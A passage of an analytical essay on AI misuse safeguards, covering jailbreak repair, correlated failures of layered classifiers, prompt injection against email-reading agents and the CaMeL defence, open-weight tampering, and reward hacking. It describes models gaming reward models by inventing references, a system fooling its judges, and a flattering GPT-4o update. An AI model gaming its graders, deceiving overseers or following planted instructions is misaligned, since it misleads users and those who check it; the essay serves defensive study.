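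*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from live use. It describes a system that the security company Sangfor has used since April 2026 to update its small safeguard classifier. Staff confirm a new threat and supply about 30 examples. The system generates about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, then retrains and tests the classifier. Some of the harmless examples closely resemble the harmful ones, so the classifier learns to respond to the request, not just its subject.

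An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. Several authors work at Sangfor, and the threats included gambling and misinformation, so the results are better evidence of speed than of how well the method would work for weapons questions.

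The company can respond to a jailbreak only after learning about it, and bounties are meant to help it learn sooner. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the company pays for reports and also buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. Peng and colleagues note that this approach works best if most people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning and use similar methods to those who aren't. That is plausible if the attackers are hobbyists, but much less so if they work for an intelligence agency.

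How much harm happens before a repair depends on how long the harmful project takes. Suppose each universal jailbreak works for seven days before the company fixes it, and attackers then need 30 days to find another. With access for only seven days in every 37, a project that needs 90 days of access would take about 450 days, while one that needs a single afternoon could be finished before the first repair.

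Clymer and colleagues allow their imaginary company a month to respond. In one of their simulations, the risk exceeded the acceptable level three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. But they assumed that an attacker needs at least two weeks, and they say their argument is hard to make where a few requests can cause great harm. Rapid repair is therefore more promising against a long weapons project than against a quick cyberattack. Even in a long project, an attacker might get the only missing step from a single answer before the safeguard is repaired.

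### When layers fail together

Companies hope that if an attack gets past one of these measures, another will stop it. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, by the US policy group ARI, gives the usual calculation. If each of five layers stops 90% of attacks and the layers fail independently, only 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, of attacks get through.

This result doesn't hold if the layers share even a small weakness. If 1% of attacks can defeat all five layers for the same reason, at least 1% get through, a thousand times as many as if the layers failed independently. Adding a sixth layer with the same weakness wouldn't stop those attacks.

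Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often layers fail together, using 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a company's database. One layer was a list of 174 fixed rules that matched patterns in the text, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
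| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second judge only halved the number of misses, while the rules cut them by a factor of eight. Yang turns such results into an effective number of layers,

n = ln(share missed by all layers) / ln(typical share missed by one layer),

where the typical share is the geometric mean. For the two judges, ln(0.052)/ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so together they were worth 1.3 independent layers. The rules and one judge were worth about two.

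A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added. Yang added extra rules that cut the rule layer's misses by 20%. But when the rule layer worked alongside any three of the judges, the extra rules stopped no additional dangerous actions, because the judges already caught everything the extra rules newly caught.

The problem could get worse as models improve. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that different language models make more similar errors as they become more capable. Two safeguards from different companies may therefore miss more of the same attacks than their separate origins suggest.

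Nobody in Yang's study was trying to get past the layers, and an attacker could look for actions that all of them miss. Layers may also add to an attacker's work without multiplying it. Two combination locks with 1,000 settings each have a million combined settings, but a thief who can tell when each one opens needs at most 2,000 tries. FAR.AI's 2025 attack succeeded on 71% of harmful requests despite classifiers on both input and output, which is a reason not to simply multiply the layers' success rates.

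If the company bans accounts and collects new training examples only when the classifier flags something, a jailbreak that the classifier misses won't trigger bans or rapid repair either. Bans and repair depend less on the classifier when some of the evidence comes from elsewhere, such as bounty reports, unusual account behaviour, payment records, or a slower model that rechecks a random sample of unflagged conversations. Even a small sample can help against repeated use. If the company rechecks 1% of conversations and the slower model recognises half of the harmful ones, someone who uses a jailbreak in 500 conversations has about a 92% chance of exposing it, while someone who uses it once has a 0.5% chance.

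## Which safety strategies should assume that classifiers can be beaten

A safety strategy can rely on a classifier that attackers sometimes beat, as long as an occasional successful attack does limited harm. That depends on how skilled the attackers are, how many tries they get, whether a single success would be catastrophic, and whether anyone can undo the damage. The table applies these four questions to seven strategies.

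| Strategy | Attackers' skill | Tries | Is one success catastrophic? | Can anyone undo it? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterring novices and small budgets | Low | Few before a ban or loss of patience | Rarely | Often | Can lean on classifiers, unless an equally capable model is easier to break |
| Delaying misuse while defenders patch | Mixed | Many | Usually not | Often | Can lean on classifiers for some months, because even a temporary barrier helps |
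| Stopping states or expert teams | Very high | As many as they can pay for | Possibly | Often not | Assume defeat, because they can outlast the classifier |
| Releasing a model's weights | Any | Unlimited | Depends on the model | No, because nobody can recall the copies | Assume defeat, because users can remove the classifier |
| Deployments where one success could cause mass death | Any | Even a few are too many | Yes | No | Assume defeat, because a low failure rate is still too high |
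| Agents that read untrusted text | Mixed | One for each page or message | Depends on what the agent may do | Sometimes | Assume defeat, and limit what the agent can do |
| Training a model against a learned judge | None needed | Millions | Not by itself | Yes, if someone notices before release | Assume defeat, because training searches for the judge's mistakes |

### Deterring beginners and buying time

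Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should not use a robust model. They compare an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust one that is less accurate by z. If a share p of inputs are attacks and every mistake does equal harm, the robust model is worth using only if z is less than p × A. If the ordinary model is right 95% of the time and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must lose less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. They would rather make attacks less common, for instance by requiring a credit card at sign-up, or by retraining the model every few months so that old attacks stop working.

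The result changes when a successful attack costs much more than an ordinary mistake. If it costs k times as much, their equation gives a largest acceptable loss of

kpA/(1 − p + kp).

If k is 1,000 and one input in 1,000 is an attack, this is 47.5 percentage points, so even a much less accurate model would be worth having. For mass-casualty misuse, k could be in the billions. But the formula assumes that a robust model is available. If it isn't, the company has to find another way to reduce the number of attacks or the harm each one does.

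Today's best classifiers are probably good enough to rely on against beginners with little money. FAR.AI's random attacks would have cost over $14,000 per universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if they had found one at all. But a beginner who fails with one model can try another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that $24 was enough to find a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for cyberattacks, and that some of the techniques came from public sites that anyone could find in about fifteen minutes. If Grok can give a beginner the same help as Fable 5, Fable 5's classifiers mainly determine which model the beginner uses. They prevent harm only where Fable 5 can give help that no poorly guarded model can.

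Delay is useful if defenders use the time. Suppose security teams repair half the remaining vulnerable computers every 30 days. If classifiers keep attackers from exploiting a flaw for 90 days, only one computer in eight is still vulnerable when they succeed. Without safeguards, attackers might hardly have to wait. Axios reported that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known Windows flaw. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that patch open-source software, and a way for business customers to scan their own code with Mythos 5.

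This kind of delay lasts only until an attacker can get similar help from an open-weight model with no classifier. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites estimates that the best open-weight models are only 6 to 12 months behind closed ones. A delay of some months helps a lot in computer security, where people can install a patch overnight, but less against a new pathogen, since even the fastest Covid vaccines took most of a year to reach the public.

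### Expert teams and single disasters

A state weapons programme can hire people as good as AISI's red-teamers, have them work on one model for months, and has good reason to hide their success. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* points out that a jailbreak loses value once used, because it becomes easier to discover and patch, and is worth more against a more capable model. A patient attacker might therefore save a good jailbreak for a stronger model. The developer would have no warning until the attacker used it, perhaps on its most dangerous model yet.

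Where one success could cause mass death, even amateurs are a problem, because there are so many of them. If 1,000 people a year tried, and a classifier and its surrounding safeguards permanently stopped 99.9% of them, one would still get through on average. The company therefore needs a barrier that still works when the classifier fails.

To choose a strategy, a government has to know what the model could do without safeguards, because tests of the safeguarded model alone don't show what to prepare for if the safeguards fail. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article published by FAR.AI, argues that companies should report tests from both before and after they add safeguards, and finds that most report only one or the other.

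Restricted access, in which the company checks who people are before giving them access, is the main alternative for dangerous skills that also have important legitimate uses. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the model, which succeeds Mythos 5, is available to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists, who apply through separate programmes. The company has also extended Project Glasswing, its partnership with cyber defenders, to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. Vetted security teams can get some of Anthropic's weaker models with reduced safeguards.

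Vetting greatly reduces the number of possible attackers, but intruders can still steal a partner's access. If each of 150 organisations independently had a 0.5% chance of such a theft each year, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 53%. Restricted models therefore still need monitoring, and perhaps classifiers for tasks that no partner should be doing.

A company can also withhold a model from the public until its safeguards are good enough, as Anthropic did with its first Mythos model. This is the most reliable protection a single company has against jailbreaks, provided nobody steals the weights. Its value falls once a competitor releases a similar model.

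Biology has a further barrier that doesn't depend on the AI company. Many firms that make DNA to order check the customer and compare the requested sequences with those of dangerous organisms. This can stop someone who got their instructions from a jailbroken model, an open-weight model or a library. But screening has gaps. In an FBI-approved test, MIT researchers obtained pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 36 of 38 suppliers. Screening software is also a kind of classifier, and attackers can try to fool it. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI-redesigned versions of toxins could get past it. Even after updates, the software missed about 3% of the versions most likely to work. Chatbot filters and DNA screening fail in fairly different ways, so they should protect better together than two chatbot filters would.

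### Released weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without its classifiers. Casper and colleagues call external filters "trivial" for such users to disable. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and people have published thousands of open-weight text models altered this way.

The developer of an open-weight model can't correct a mistake in copies people have already downloaded, either. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI also can't monitor what people do with their copies or ban users.

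Older software had the same weakness. Raff and colleagues generally advise against robust models, but they make an exception for programs that customers install on their own machines. Security researchers studied an ordinary customer's copy of the antivirus program Cylance and learned how to make it approve malicious files. In another experiment, attacks succeeded 100% of the time when the attacker knew everything about the target, but at most 33% of the time when the attacker's knowledge was realistically incomplete.

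A developer who wants to release weights safely therefore has to change the model itself. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing documents about dangerous biology before training could keep a model ignorant of the subject. They used a list of keywords to flag about 8% of the documents as suspicious. In one version, they removed everything flagged. In another, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those that looked harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

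The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered text. These models did no better than chance on one set of questions about dual-use biology, and showed no loss of ability in other subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing topics by training them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

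O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost around $136 at $4 an hour per processor. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting the right text than getting the computing power. The dataset they used for retraining and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That dataset was a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material.

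Filtering also didn't stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Adding circuit breakers, which scramble a model's activations on harmful topics, helped. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. An attacker who already has the information gains less from the model, though the model could still explain or apply it.

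Later work has had mixed results. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered a model's training text and periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting the unwanted material. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for that material. With a one-billion-parameter model, attackers would need more than 20 times as much retraining text to restore the knowledge as they would after filtering alone.

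*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a reason to distrust such figures. A model trained only on safe text contains no information from the documents the developer removed, but this doesn't determine how quickly it could learn them later. The researchers took the *Deep Ignorance* models and rewrote some of the unfiltered model's weights in a different form that left its behaviour unchanged. The rewritten model relearned the dangerous material more slowly than the filtered model did, although it had never lost any of it. Slow relearning in a test is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, and an attacker might find a form of the weights in which relearning is faster.

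Filtering may also work for some harms and not others. Casper and colleagues note that one attempt to filter gpt-oss's training data was ineffective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds filtering more effective at limiting broad areas of knowledge than narrow behaviours. This makes sense, since knowledge of virology comes from a limited set of documents, while a model can learn rudeness or obedience from almost any part of its training data.

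Data removal can make released weights less dangerous, but nobody has shown that it makes a highly capable model safe to release. If testers still find a serious danger after tampering with the model, the developer's only dependable option is to keep the weights private.

### Agents that read untrusted text

Anyone who can write text that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, can attack the agent. Suppose you ask an agent to send the notes from Tuesday's meeting to Bob, and one of your emails contains a hidden instruction to send them to a stranger. A classifier could scan each email for planted instructions, but the attacker can keep rewriting the message until one version gets through.

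CaMeL, the 2025 design that was among the strongest in *AutoDojo*'s tests, limits what the agent can do even if a planted instruction fools the language model. It works roughly like this:

1. One language model reads only your request and writes a short program: find the notes, look up Bob's address, send the notes there.
2. A separate model reads the emails and extracts the facts the program needs. It has no power to send anything.
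3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels every piece of data with its origin.
4. Before each action, the software checks the labels against fixed rules, such as "never send private notes to an address that came from an untrusted email".

The stranger's instruction can't add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never reads the email. If the instruction changes the address that the second model extracts, the label shows where the address came from, and the software blocks the message or asks you. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox, which controls what kinds of action an agent may take. A sandbox that lets the agent send email will also let it send the message to the stranger.

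Rewording the instruction doesn't help the attacker, because the guarantee doesn't rely on recognising malicious text. But the guarantee holds only if someone writes the right rules, and a planted message can still corrupt the content of an answer, for example by making the agent's summary of a contract wrong. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that the programs use a restricted form of Python with some features that make it hard to guarantee where information flows. It recommends a purpose-built language instead.

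*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents, CaMeL was substantially more secure than several common defences and only modestly less useful. It also examines how one agent may pass a planted instruction to another, a problem the original design left unsolved. Companies that can't accept CaMeL's restrictions have simpler options, such as asking the user to confirm payments or giving the agent a copy of a database instead of the original.

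### Training against a learned judge

Companies train chatbots partly by having another model, called a reward model, grade their answers. The reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and can then score millions of new answers. Training adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores.

A reward model faces a more persistent attack than any safeguard classifier, even if nobody intends harm. A training run that grades 1,000 answers at each of 100,000 steps makes 100 million attempts, gets an exact score for each one, and never risks a ban. Suppose the reward model slightly overrates answers with long lists of references. Some answers will have longer lists by chance and get higher scores, so training makes long lists more common. If invented references score as well as real ones, the chatbot may learn to invent them, which would raise its scores while making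 its answers worse.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* mentions a system that learned to make its human judges believe it had grasped an object when it hadn't. Reward models for language can also give high scores to gibberish. To limit this, developers commonly train the chatbot to maximise

E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where r(y) is the reward model's score for an answer y and E is the average over answers. KL measures how far the chatbot π has moved from π₀, the version it started as, and β sets how heavily to penalise that movement. The penalty keeps the chatbot close to the kind of answers that the reward model learned to judge. A larger β gives more protection but allows less improvement.

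Gleave and his colleagues at FAR.AI rated several alignment methods by how likely the model being aligned is to exploit a "helper", a second model that trains or checks it. They call the ratings subjective.

| Method | Main model's ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
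| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification, in which a model trained by imitation tackles hard questions by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools that test or inspect a finished model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

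The incentive is high in the first two rows because training aims to increase the helper's score. Imitation avoids this because the model only has to match the examples, but it limits the model to roughly human ability. In iterated distillation and amplification, the model has a lot of information about its own weaknesses, but it does better by avoiding questions that would make its copies fail.

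An auditing tool is safer because the main model isn't trained on its results. That protection weakens if the developers adjust the training and try again whenever a model fails. If a flawed model has a 5% chance of passing each audit, and the developers audit up to twenty retrained versions without removing the flaw, the chance that one passes is 64%. A company would run a similar risk if it trained its chatbot not to trigger the company's output classifier, because the chatbot might learn to write harmful answers that the classifier misses.

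Gleave and his colleagues think there is a 35% chance that robustness will never be solved, so they recommend methods that still work when the helper is vulnerable. One is to limit how hard the system searches for high scores. For example, a chatbot could write several answers and give the user the one that the reward model scores highest, with no further training. If the reward model badly overrates one answer in 10,000, the chance that the chatbot writes at least one such answer is 0.16% when it writes 16 answers and 63% when it writes 10,000.

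Another is to return the main model to an earlier version from time to time and retrain it with the latest reward model. The reward model then only has to avoid being fooled repeatedly by the same trick. If the retrained model is very different from the one it replaces, the older reward model may have had a flaw that training exploited. These are research proposals, and repeatedly retraining a large model would be expensive. Developers can also keep some of their tests out of training, so that at least those scores stay informative.

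### A safety case for misuse safeguards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The example by Clymer and colleagues is for an imaginary AI assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The company has to show that releasing it doesn't raise the expected harm above a chosen limit. Its argument rests on three claims:

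- The assistant can raise the risk that much only by helping novices, and only along one known route to harm.
- The safeguards and the company's policies keep the risk from that route below the limit.
- The safeguards will stay in place.

These claims already exclude several strategies in the first table. The argument doesn't cover expert teams, and nobody could make the third claim about a model whose weights are public.

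Most of the work goes into the second claim. Red-teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests that the safeguard designers haven't seen. They earn large bonuses for success, own no shares in the company, and may use anything a novice could find or buy. The company records how long each of them takes and estimates E(r), the total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. This is where the time to jailbreak enters the argument. As in the earlier calculation, E(r) is added to the time that the project would take without safeguards. The yearly risk is then

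R = a·D·∫ p(t)·f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from each success. The chance of success after t days with the safeguards in place is p(t), and f(t) describes how attackers differ in the time they are willing to spend. The integral averages the chance of success over all of them. The company subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant and compares the rest with its limit.

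The project in the earlier example needs 100 answers and takes 20 days without safeguards. Suppose that ten novices a year would persist for those 20 days, and that each one who finishes has a 1% chance of causing the disaster. Without safeguards, there would be one disaster every 10 years. Suppose also that attackers give up at a steady rate, and that only one in ten lasts another 60 days. The share who last another E days is then 10^(−E/60).

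If evading the safeguards takes an estimated 60 days, one novice a year finishes, and the expected rate is one disaster every 100 years. A company whose limit is one every 50 years can release the assistant. If the estimate falls to six days, 79% of the novices finish, the rate is one disaster every 13 years, and the safeguards prevent 21% of disasters instead of 90%. The company can't justify the release if the estimate is below 42 days.

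A tenfold error or change is quite possible. Davies found a difference of about that size between companies' safeguards. A universal jailbreak could also cut the time needed by that much overnight. Sixty days for 100 answers means over 14 hours of evasion for each one. Someone who spends six days finding a universal jailbreak does that work only once, and anyone they share it with has almost no work to do.

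Clymer and colleagues therefore require the company to keep testing its safeguards after release, and to restrict access if it can't fix them. But the month they allow for this might be too long here. An attacker who needs six days for the jailbreak and 20 for the project could finish before the month is over.

My numbers couldn't replace a real estimate, and the company's might not be much better, because nobody can measure how many would-be attackers there are or how soon they give up. But the company can use the calculation to work out how far its safeguards can weaken before it has to act, which it can't do with a list of red-teaming results.

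*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes other ways to argue that a release is safe. Two such arguments still hold when someone finds a jailbreak. A company might show that the model couldn't cause serious harm even without safeguards, which is what data removal is meant to achieve. Or society might become better able to cope with misuse, for instance by using AI to find and repair flaws in critical infrastructure.

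### The cost of planning for defeat

People who would rely more on classifiers can reply that every alternative also prevents useful work. Anthropic's head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, conceded in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that the company's caution would keep some legitimate security work away from Fable 5. Vetting favours organisations that are already well connected, and it gives Anthropic and OpenAI great influence over who can defend themselves with the best tools. A small hospital with one IT technician may need the help more than a bank, but find it harder to get approved.

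The downsides are especially clear for software flaws. Anthropic itself cites the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more from published vulnerabilities than attackers do. In June, ordinary users also briefly lost access to Fable 5 because a government treated a narrow jailbreak as an emergency.

Open weights have benefits that a hosted model can't fully replace. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, let independent researchers study the safety of a nearly state-of-the-art system. Open models also make people less dependent on a few companies. Removing dangerous material from the training data preserves these benefits but also removes useful knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tries to reduce this loss by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, since harmless documents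 often contain a few unwanted tokens.

The two sides can disagree without either being careless. Suppose releasing a model would bring $10 billion a year in benefits, and the worst misuse would cost $10 trillion. Withholding the model is worthwhile only if that lowers the yearly chance of disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points, and nobody can reliably estimate such a small probability. If a competitor is about to release an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, withholding might hardly lower the risk.

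The objection is strong against treating every misuse as a possible catastrophe. Classifiers can manage the risk from most help with finding software flaws, because defenders also benefit from that help and can repair much of the damage. The objection is much weaker for detailed help with a pandemic weapon, because few people lose access and a company can vet them individually.

A developer that assumes its classifiers can be beaten can still give some people access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could remove dual-use biology from a hosted model's training data, then let trusted scientists connect the model to a database that contains it. Anyone else who jailbroke the model would get much less of that information. For open-weight models, Casper and colleagues recommend research on staged release, in which the developer offers limited access first and watches how people use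 the model. Researchers would wait longer for the weights, but the developer could still change its plans if something went wrong.
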